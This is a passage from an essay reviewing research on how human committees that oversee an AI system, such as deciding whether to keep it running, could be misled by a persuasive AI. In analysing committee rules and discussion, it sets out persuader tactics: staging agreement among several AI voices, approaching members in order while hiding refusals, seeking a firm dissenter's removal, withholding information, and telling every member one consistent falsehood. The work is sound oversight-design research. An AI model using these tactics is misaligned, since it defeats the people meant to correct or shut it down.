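An AI system may be able to start a cascade without first persuading a human member, because it can supply several voices that agree with each other.

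Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan make 50 predictions each, about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and could then change their answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first answers. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks, but five gave no further benefit.

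The table gives the share of cases in which participants who disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to its answer.

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser clearly reduced switching in two of the three tasks, but in the income task the drop from 88% to 74% could have been chance. The harm from unanimity is clearest in the three-adviser panels. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer and faced a wrong majority kept their answer 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous, compared with 60% if one dissented. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating.

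Participants had reason to take unanimity seriously, because the advisers were honest, their predictions varied, and they were more accurate when they all agreed. The agreement of five advisers under one persuader's control would be worth no more than a single opinion, so it would be a mistake to treat it the same way.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, staged agreement among AI agents. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual question and a question of values with three agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed while two took the participant's side. In a third version, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

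On factual questions, the united opposition moved opinions fastest and furthest, and raised participants' confidence sooner than a lone dissenter did. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that people may experience growing agreement as accumulating evidence, even when nobody has offered new evidence. Effects on questions of values were smaller and less consistent.

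However, only 10 of the 41 participants who faced united opposition on a factual question moved steadily towards the agents' view, while 24 went back and forth and 7 became more convinced of their original position. Some suspected coordination when the agents sounded scripted or switched sides without explanation. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, a fuller account of the same experiment, Lee and Lee report that a persistent lone dissenter had less influence at first but sometimes produced slower, deeper changes of mind. A persuader could use lone dissent in this way, just as a truthful critic could.

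*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a cascade. An AI persuader encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Most of them shared the chat with a second AI agent, Yuu, which the persuader was also trying to convince. Yuu began as a sceptic. In some conversations it was persuaded in the third of five exchanges, and in others it never was.

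Participants' acceptance jumped when Yuu, their companion, gave in. By the end, people who had first chatted with Yuu about everyday habits had changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, if it gave in than if it held out. Yuu giving in had significantly less effect on people who did not have that friendly chat first.

But participants whose companion gave in were not persuaded significantly more than those who had no companion. Part of the jump may only have made up for Yuu's early doubts, which had made participants more resistant than people who faced the persuader alone. A companion that held out reduced attitude change by 0.36 points compared with having no companion. The evidence that a holdout protects people is therefore stronger than the evidence that a convert endangers them. The study also used a topic on which most people already agree with the persuader.

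Larger groups may be more vulnerable. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that the pressure to conform grows with the proportion of AI agents in a mixed group, and that people resist the agents less after sustained exposure. Less capable models did not have this influence, even in large numbers.

### The value of order and of one dissenter

The running example shows how much the order in which the persuader approaches members could matter. Five members again face a case that is equally likely to be strong or weak.

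Suppose the persuader approaches the five members one at a time and keeps any refusals quiet. Once one member approves, those not yet approached follow her without examining the case. A persuader who needs all five votes must therefore convince the first member. One who needs only three can fail with the first two members and still succeed by convincing the third, because the last two will follow her.

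The table compares this with members who judge alone, and with a committee in which one of the five is a dissenter whom the persuader can't win over. The fourth column includes only the effect of her vote. In the last column, her example also halves every other member's chance of being misled. That halving is an assumption. It is milder than the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments, but a good argument may be harder to resist than several people giving the same wrong answer.

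| Members the persuader must win | All judge alone | Won over in order | Firm dissenter, vote only | Firm dissenter, vote and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.5% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 59.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 63.5% | 47.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

Order helps the persuader most when every member must approve, because the cascade replaces five judgments with one. If the persuader always has a strong case, its chance under unanimity rises from 59% to 90%. Real members will not all follow so readily, so these figures are close to the most a persuader could gain this way. Making refusals visible would help the committee where fewer approvals are needed. If members followed the first person's refusal as readily as her approval, the persuader's chance would be 50% under every rule.

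When every member must approve, a firm dissenter can block a proposal without convincing anyone else. A persuader that can't change her mind then has a strong reason to get her removed from the committee.

Under majority rule, the dissenter's vote alone lowers the persuader's chance by only 2.4 percentage points, while her example lowers it by another 35. So she does little to stop the persuader if her colleagues don't know she disagrees, or learn it only after they have voted. When the persuader needs just one member, it can approach another member, and it still has a better than even chance even if the dissenter is influential.

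These figures apply to a system that should be stopped. A member who refuses every request would also stop safe systems, and once her colleagues knew this, they would learn as little from her refusals as from a champion's approvals. Her example can influence them only if they have seen her approve when the evidence was good.

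## Whether discussion among members exposes a false case

In the cases covered so far, members influence one another mainly by showing which way they lean. Discussion also lets them give reasons, which is the best argument for having a committee. Members who compare the private messages they received can catch a persuader that told them conflicting things, as in the earlier examples. They can also share what they know. If an AI system claims it spent the night running backups, one member may know that the backup server was off. Even members who heard the same account may notice different weak points in it.

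### Catching liars together

Most people are poor at telling lies from truth. In 2015 Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested whether groups do better. Individuals and three-person groups watched videos of people who might be lying. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, the groups in the first experiment were right 61.7% of the time and the individuals 53.6%. Nearly all of the advantage came from spotting lies, which groups did 63.9% of the time and individuals 51.2%.

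Klein and Epley also averaged the judgments of three people who had not talked to each other. These artificial groups were right only 54% of the time, so the improvement came from discussion rather than from combining separate judgments. This is encouraging for a committee facing a persuader, because the members of each group had all watched the same performance. They had no conflicting stories to compare, but they could still tell each other what they had noticed.

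But the improvement was small, as Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* also points out, and the groups still missed more than a third of the lies. Results from other studies conflict on whether groups do better at all. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, cites two more studies in which groups did better and two in which they did not. In its own experiment, 250 people judged whether written accounts of holidays were true. Most then read the verdicts and reasons of between one and 13 other people, while the rest read a neutral summary of the account, and everyone judged again. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%, and some of the gain may have come from having a second look. People who read 13 sets of reasons did not do significantly better than people who read one.

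Discussion had a clearer effect in *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026). In this study, 111 students rated two fake and two real news stories on a six-point scale. Each student then discussed one of the fake stories with two others for six minutes, worked alone to write down arguments about the other fake story, and rated both again. Accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 for the story they discussed, but only from 3.88 to 4.08 for the story they considered alone, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

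Good judgments also spread more easily than bad ones. Of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate than they were, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate, only 16 got worse. In four groups everyone at first believed the fake story, and 5 of those 12 students ended up rejecting it.

The students were slightly less accurate at recognizing real news after discussion. Carbone and colleagues suggest that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, but only factual evidence can establish that it is true. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general suspicion, which would help a committee facing a dangerous AI system but hinder one judging a safe system. The experiment used only two fake stories.

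### When truth wins

Discussion works best on problems whose answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. The psychologist Peter Wason devised one in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

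David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved this problem alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. At the individual rate, even among groups of six, only 43% would include someone who could solve it alone. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Psychologists say "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer if even one member proposes it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this with their argumentative theory, which holds that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. On this account, people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's, so someone working alone tends to find reasons for whatever answer came to mind first, while in a group someone else will look for flaws. Carbone and colleagues cite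 an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and others in which only 5% of people changed their answer after justifying it aloud. Discussion in small groups corrected many more errors, and the quality of an argument mattered more than the confidence of the person making it.

Discussion can make a committee that votes by majority much harder to mislead, but the effect depends on how many members must see the flaw before they can convince the rest. In the running example, the persuader's strong case wins a majority 99% of the time if the five members don't talk. If one member who sees the flaw is enough to convince the others, the persuader has to mislead all five, just as if each had a veto, and succeeds 59% of the time. If it takes two members who see the flaw, the persuader succeeds 92% of the time.

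*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) lists four conditions for the right answer to prevail in a group, taken from the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis. The members must share a standard for judging answers, have enough information between them to find the right one, and be able to recognize it when somebody states it. Whoever has the answer must also have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Wason's puzzle meets all four, but judging a stranger's honesty from a video hardly meets them, which may be why groups improved so little on it.

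A persuader can interfere with each of these conditions. It can withhold information, rebut an objection in advance so that the objection sounds weak when a member raises it, or give the committee so much detail that time runs out.

Kerr and colleagues add that an answer only has to be correct by the group's own standards to win in this way. By the standards of Galileo's inquisitors, everything plainly revolved around the Earth, although Galileo could show them moons circling Jupiter. A falsehood that looks like a proof could therefore spread through a committee just as a truth does. The one relevant study in their review found that spurious arguments from lawyers swayed juries more than individual jurors. One study cannot settle the matter, but this one is closer to the case of a persuader than experiments with a deck of cards are.

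Groups also settle on the right answer less often when some members don't take part. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 groups that had discussed Wason's puzzle by online chat. In 11 groups every member ended with the right answer, and in 13 every member ended with the same wrong answer. The rest did not fully agree, partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted. Average accuracy still rose in 41 groups and fell in only four.

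Shao then replaced the people with AI agents, each of which started from one participant's original answer. In the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, the humans reached full agreement 51% of the time. The agents did so 85% of the time with the model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao relabelled the cards so that the model could not recall the well-known answer, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. An organization that used copies of one model as committee members could easily mistake such agreement for the result of a thorough debate.

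### How a group combines its members' errors

On many questions, no member can prove the answer to the others, and the group usually settles on what most members believed at the start. Kerr and colleagues calculated how this changes the rate of an error that individuals tend to make. If each of three members is independently wrong 60% of the time, all three are wrong 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are wrong 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is wrong 65% of the time. If each member is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 35% of the time. As in the jury theorems, majority rule moves the error rate further from 50%, and the effect grows with the size of the group. With eleven members, an individual error rate of 60% becomes a majority error rate of 75%.

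The table compares this with other ways three people might reach a decision. The columns give the chance that each member is wrong before the discussion, and the entries give the chance that the group is wrong after it.

| How the group decides | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 2.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% | 97.2% |
| Truth wins | 0.1% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 72.9% |
| Each view with any support is equally likely to win | 13.6% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 86.4% |
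| Falsehood wins | 27.1% | 78.4% | 93.6% | 99.9% |

Groups may behave as in the third row when their members care little about the question or want above all to avoid conflict. In the last row, an extreme case, the false argument is so compelling that one convinced member persuades all the others.

Experiments disagree about whether groups are more biased than individuals, as one would expect when so much depends on how a group decides. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 relevant studies, covering 15 kinds of bias. Groups were more likely than individuals to keep spending on a failing project because of what they had already spent, but less likely to keep believing a theory after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. On some biases the studies contradicted each other. Groups increased bias more often than they reduced it, but the difference was too small to support a general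 rule.

A persuader's influence on a majority vote also depends on how close the question is. The vote would protect a committee least when the evidence is finely balanced. Suppose a persuader can raise each member's chance of error by ten percentage points. If each member's chance rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that a majority of three errs rises by 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%. If each member's chance rises from 5% to 15%, the majority's rises by only about five points, from 0.7% to 6.1%. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) describes a similar prediction about courts. Earlier research had suggested that juries pay less attention than individual jurors to information they should ignore, but the analysis by Kerr and colleagues implied that this would hold only in relatively extreme cases.

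Groups tend to move further in the direction their members already lean, which psychologists call group polarization. Kerr and colleagues show that majority rule is enough to produce it. A persuader might therefore only need to make most members lean slightly toward a false case before they meet, and the meeting would move the group the rest of the way.

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, had 250 students judge in groups of five whether statements about politics and general knowledge, including claims by real politicians, were true. Some groups voted without talking, and others could first chat for up to three minutes. On hard statements, which fewer than 40% of people had judged correctly beforehand, the majority was right 22% of the time without chat and 44% with it. On easy statements, chat lowered the majority's accuracy from 92% to 83%. Talking therefore reduced the errors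 that majority voting produces when most members start out wrong, which is the reverse of polarization.

Burdea and Woon found that on easy statements, chat raised the accuracy of individual votes from 77% to 81% but lowered the accuracy of group decisions from 92% to 83%. This is probably because members who had talked tended to be wrong together. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time would produce a correct majority 92% of the time, as the groups without chat did. If each were right 81% of the time, the majority would be correct 95% of the time, but the groups that talked reached only 83%. On hard statements, individual votes and group decisions after a chat were both right 44% of the time. Five people who had talked for a few minutes were therefore about as reliable as one person who was somewhat better informed.

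Discussion could make a committee in which every member has a veto more likely to approve a false case, even if it makes each member less likely to be wrong. On the hard statements, each person voted wrongly 67% of the time without chat, so five independent voters would all have been wrong 13.5% of the time. With chat, each person voted wrongly 56% of the time. If the discussion always brought everyone to the same view, all five would also be wrong 56% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, since some groups presumably stayed divided.

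In the running example, a persuader with a strong case succeeds against five members with vetoes 59% of the time, but 99% of the time if the majority always persuades the doubters to agree. Discussion can make a majority committee much safer if a doubter wins the argument, but it can make a committee that requires unanimity much less safe if a doubter gives in.

### What members leave out

Members can correct one another only with facts that somebody mentions. In the 1980s the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus began to study hidden profiles, in which the facts taken together favor one option but each member's share favors another. In *Group decision making*, Collins describes one such experiment, in which groups chose a student president. When every member had all the facts, groups picked the best candidate 83% of the time. When the facts were split up so that each member's share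 pointed to a weaker candidate, groups rarely picked the best one, although they still had all the facts between them.

Facts known to every member are more likely to come up in discussion than facts known to only one, partly because more people can mention them. If each of five members has a one-in-four chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 25% of the time. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of groups with a hidden profile, in which members must pool facts they hold separately to find the right answer. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had full information.

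Discussion may not expose a persuader who tells different members different things, because groups tend to leave out information that only one member has. If two members have heard contradictory stories and each has a one-in-four chance of mentioning theirs, both stories come up only 6% of the time. If all five members have heard stories that contradict each other, with the same chance of mentioning them, at least two of the stories come up 37% of the time.

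A chairperson could raise these figures to nearly 100% by asking each member in turn to report what the system told them. Carbone and colleagues used a similar round, in which all three students gave their arguments before free discussion began.

Groups may also stop talking too soon. In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022) gave each member of a five-person group a clue about which of two boxes they faced, and let the group chat before voting. When chatting was free, the voting rule made little difference. When it cost money, groups that needed only a majority chatted much less often, and so did groups in which a single vote could block one of the two answers. Groups that needed all five members to agree on either answer chatted in all but one of 640 cases, and they made the best decisions.

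Their design helped produce this result, because the voting rule also governed how the chat started and ended. In the groups that needed full agreement, one member could start a conversation, but all five had to agree to end it. A committee with any voting rule could copy that feature by letting any one member insist on further discussion. As with Coughlan's jurors, though, talking longer helps only if members have their own clues to share.

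### If everyone has heard the same falsehood

A persuader that expects the members to talk to each other has good reason to keep its story consistent. It can still emphasize test results to the engineer and contracts to the lawyer, as long as the two accounts don't contradict each other. If it tells every member the same plausible falsehood, they will learn from discussion only that they all heard the same thing, and a careless committee might mistake that for corroboration.

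Whether discussion exposes the false case then depends on what the members know or notice for themselves. If an engineer has an independent log showing that the system was active when it claimed to be idle, she meets the conditions for truth to win, because she can show her colleagues the log and they can check it in a minute. If she only finds the system's explanation a little too smooth, she may be just as right, but she has nothing to demonstrate. Her view will probably count as one opinion among five, and a majority the persuader has already convinced will outvote her or change her mind.

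The experiments on lies and fake news suggest that pooling vague doubts helps people detect falsehoods, but none of the experiments involved anything like a capable AI system that had prepared for the committee's questions. It therefore seems unwise to rely on discussion to expose a false case unless at least one member has evidence that did not come from the system.

### Appointed critics

Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which this led groups to re-examine their assumptions more often and reach better decisions. Challenging questions seem to work better than flat disagreement.

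The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulate more original thinking than devil's advocates, who are assigned to disagree. Someone who doesn't believe an argument may not find its most persuasive form, and colleagues who know it is only a role can dismiss it. People in the role may also worry about whether the group still accepts them. A devil's advocate who has already been convinced by the persuader has to argue for a conclusion she thinks is wrong, and she may unintentionally do it badly. An organization can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can choose members who are already known to have doubts.

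Chiang and colleagues tried a language model as the devil's advocate, because it has no standing in the group to lose. They put 350 people into 120 small groups, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An AI adviser gave each group a recommendation. The adviser was wrong more often than right about Black defendants with few previous offences, because the researchers had left such people out of its training data. In most groups, a devil's advocate based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 challenged either the adviser or the group's majority. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

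Of the four versions of the critic tested, only the one that challenged the adviser throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. That result barely reached significance and, with four versions tested, could easily be luck. The critics that challenged the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice, the effect a committee facing a persuader would most need.

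The groups with the most successful critic talked for longer and made the best predictions, but they rated their own performance lowest and thought less of the information from their teammates. An organization that judged its critic by the committee's satisfaction might therefore get rid of a useful one. Some participants grew tired of critics that repeated themselves, and one suggested letting the devil "dance by its own".

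GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its failures are poor evidence of what a better critic could do. A better critic would also be a second persuasive system with access to every member, and if both ran on the same model, it might accept the same false claims. A more basic limitation, according to Chiang and colleagues, is that they gave their critic the adviser's recommendations but no information about how they had trained the adviser, so it could not identify which recommendations to distrust. They suggest giving the critic that information, which would let it raise specific objections that the members could check.

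## Experiments on people and groups addressed by the same machine

In the running example, a strong case misleads each member 90% of the time. That figure is invented, and measured effects of real AI systems are smaller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations.

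### How persuasive current systems are

In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised agreement by about 13 points relative to that group. The table shows the results for human persuaders.

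| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

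Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different kinds of human persuader. If a committee has five opponents and each independently has a 48% chance of changing sides, the AI wins a majority 46% of the time and all five votes 2.5% of the time. For the most persuasive kind of human, at 34%, the figures are 22% and 0.5%. Requiring unanimity means both persuaders nearly always fail, but it also increases the ratio between their success rates. These numbers are only a rough guide, since changing a survey answer is presumably easier than changing a vote that has consequences.

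The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the different kinds of persuader, opinion change correlated closely with the number of checkable claims and less closely with the number of accurate ones.

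Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A committee therefore can't count on its members to sense when a persuader is making false claims.

An organization could make an AI system answer its committee briefly and slowly. This would be easy to do, but it would only reduce the system's persuasiveness to that of a coached elite debater, who still moves opinion by nearly ten points.

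The fourth experiment also found an effect on donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading would do little to protect a committee that votes on the day it hears the case.

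### Similar shifts in unlike people

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the people they tried to persuade into 49 subgroups, using 14 characteristics that included demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the subgroups. This gives no sign that the AI loses its advantage with any familiar type of person, though the result concerns the AI's lead over humans and not its own effect. The lead was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

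Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that, across all kinds of persuasion, the same information moves people with very different starting opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one of his experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. Republicans liked the idea more than Democrats did, by over one point on a seven-point scale among online workers and by about two and a half points among policy professionals. The article moved both parties towards the flat tax in both samples, by between half a point and a point.

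Coppock puts the usual effect of an article or advertisement at around five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. He does not claim that different groups shift by exactly the same amount, but in his experiments he never found information that pushed one group towards a view and another away from it. He accepts that this probably happens sometimes.

Shifting every member's opinion by the same amount can still leave them divided on the decision. Suppose five members rate their support for keeping an AI system running at 15, 30, 40, 55 and 70 out of 100, and each votes to approve if her rating is above 50. A persuader who adds 13 points to every rating raises them to 28, 43, 53, 68 and 83. This changes only one member's vote, but it raises the approvals from two to three, which is a majority. To win all five votes, the persuader would have to raise every rating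 by more than 35 points.

If shifts were perfectly parallel, members would change sides in order from least to most opposed, so any message that won over the most opposed member would also win over the other four. Under unanimity, the persuader's chance against the committee would therefore equal its chance against that member alone.

Real people vary more than this. Coppock's evidence is about averages across large groups, and two Democrats can react differently to the same article even if Democrats and Republicans react alike on average. Similar averages also don't show how often two members are misled together, which a committee needs to know.

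The 48% of opponents who changed sides might have been persuaded independently of one another, or the case might convince everybody on 48% of occasions and nobody on the rest. Two opponents who heard the same case would both change sides 23% of the time if the successes were independent, and 48% of the time if they depended only on the case. The rate in every subgroup would be 48% either way, so we cannot use the subgroup results to distinguish between these possibilities.

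Differences between topics are one source of correlation, though perhaps a minor one. The AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy proposals. Suppose its chance of converting an opponent were 38% on half the topics and 58% on the rest. Two like members would then both change sides 24% of the time (the square of the average plus the variance), compared with 23% if the chance were 48% on every topic. Differences between good and bad arguments on one topic could matter much more. To measure them, researchers would have to give each of many arguments to many people and see whether the successes cluster around particular arguments.

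### Two-person crews

Researchers have compared pairs and groups with individuals more often when a machine gives advice than when it tries to persuade. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment that tested something close to a two-person rule.

Students flew a simulated aircraft in 96 crews, half with one person and half with two. A computerized aid gave instructions on when to press certain buttons. The aid was usually right, but six times it gave an instruction that the instruments on the same screen showed to be wrong. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. Skitka called following one of these wrong instructions a commission error.

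Participants made an average of 3.25 commission errors, in which they followed a false instruction, out of a possible six, and having a second person made no significant difference. If two people had each followed false instructions independently at that rate, and both had been needed to act, there would have been fewer than two such errors on average.

But the crews didn't work under that rule. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had no veto. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a busy observer than about a person with a second key. Many two-person rules depend on the observer, though. The second member of an Air Force team, for example, has to notice a wrong step before she can stop it.

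Skitka also tried telling participants that they must check every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to each one. Neither helped significantly. Explaining the two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids lowered commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Nothing reduced the other kind, missing a problem because the aid did not announce it.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in a training exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. An AI that would otherwise persuade half of them would persuade 37% after the training. With five independent members, its chance of winning all five votes would fall from 3.1% to 0.7%, and its chance of winning a majority from 50% to 26%. Training every member therefore helps under either rule, even if it doesn't make their errors more independent.

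Such training may also make people resist honest requests. The AI succeeded less often with trained people in all three scenarios, including a donation appeal that the researchers considered ethical, although the trained people who did donate gave more.

### Groups that followed wrong advice more often

Commission errors are a form of *overreliance*, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared overreliance in 92 groups and 93 individuals. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the same task as in the researchers' later experiment with a devil's advocate.

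Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used for this purpose. The program was right on only 57% of the cases from which the researchers drew the task. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Just over half the groups had three members, and the rest had two.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
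| Rejected the program when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups agreed with the program more, whether it was right or wrong, and because the program's advice was so poor, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Groups followed the wrong prediction 68% of the time, which ordinary majority influence would not explain. If three people each independently follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, a majority follows it 54% of the time. If a group accepts the prediction unless every member objects, the figure rises to 90% for three members and 78% for two. The actual figure lies between these patterns, as if the program had something like an extra vote.

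In the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the program's prediction, and members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine".

A rule that forces a divided group to agree is therefore risky when the machine's opinion is the easiest compromise. A shutdown committee doesn't need such a rule if the AI system stops by default, because the system will stop even if the members remain divided.

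Discussion did have some benefits. When groups correctly overruled the program, they were more confident in their answer than individuals were. Groups whose members judged defendants in less similar ways also relied on the program less.

### Groups that resisted better

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite on logic puzzles. They had 46 master's students work alone or in teams of four, with advice from a simulated AI that gave the right answer to 13 of 19 puzzles. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Teams finished with 75% to 79% of answers correct, and individuals with 69%.

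Some teams discussed each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer. Combining their members' first answers, weighted by confidence, would have given 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice then reduced it to 19. Compared with the teams that saw the AI's answer before talking, these teams were less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject good advice, and they ended up slightly less accurate.

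This study had too few teams to overturn the findings of Chiang and colleagues, but there are good reasons why the results might differ. A student who solves a logic puzzle such as Wason's cards can show the others why the answer is right, while nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Natali's participants also wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's, which is one way to keep members' judgments independent.

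A colleague's opinion can weaken a machine's influence even without a discussion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Always showing them a second opinion made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

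The second opinion had similar effects whether it was labeled as coming from a person or from another AI. The effects were larger when it disagreed with the first AI more often. A second member whom the persuader has already convinced would therefore be unlikely to provide this protection.

### Advice that made errors less alike

He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool and tutor?* that giving several people the same adviser can make their mistakes more alike, depending on when they receive the advice.

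The researchers taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer, then had each trainee judge 30 scans alone. Some had help from an AI during training, some while judging the scans, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. They then combined the trainees' answers into imaginary three-person committees that decided by majority vote, and calculated how accurate these committees would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

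| AI help | One trainee | Three-person majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI help, correlated errors lowered the committees' accuracy by about five percentage points. Help during training made each trainee more accurate but increased this loss to more than six points, perhaps because they all learned to look at the scans in the same way. Help while judging reduced the loss to about two points.

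He and colleagues also counted how many other trainees made each mistake. This number falls when people make fewer mistakes, even if their errors are just as alike, so it needs a baseline. Without AI help, 47 of the other 83 trainees in the group shared the average mistake, compared with about 27 if all the scans had been equally hard. With AI help while judging, the figures were 26 and about 20. The errors had become less alike as well as less frequent.

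A likely reason is that inexperienced people already share misconceptions. An adviser that is usually right can correct some of their shared mistakes and leave more of their individual ones. The trainees also kept judging the scans for themselves. Those who had the AI's help only while judging disagreed with it on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of those it got wrong.

In a second experiment, trainees had the AI's help for 15 scans and then judged another 15 without it. They remained more accurate than trainees who had never had help, and their errors were still less alike.

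Sharing a source of information can evidently make a group more reliable, so shielding a committee from every common adviser would be a mistake. But this AI was honest, and its errors did not occur on scans where someone would have gained from them. A persuader can be accurate about everything members can check while giving them a false answer on the point that decides the vote.

### An AI in the members' discussion

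An AI that takes part in a committee's meeting can influence the decision without arguing for anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), tested AI facilitators with 879 people in groups of three. Each group spent five minutes discussing how to divide money among three charities, and the answers helped determine how the researchers gave away $7,200. The facilitators were meant to help the groups agree and had no instructions to favor any charity.

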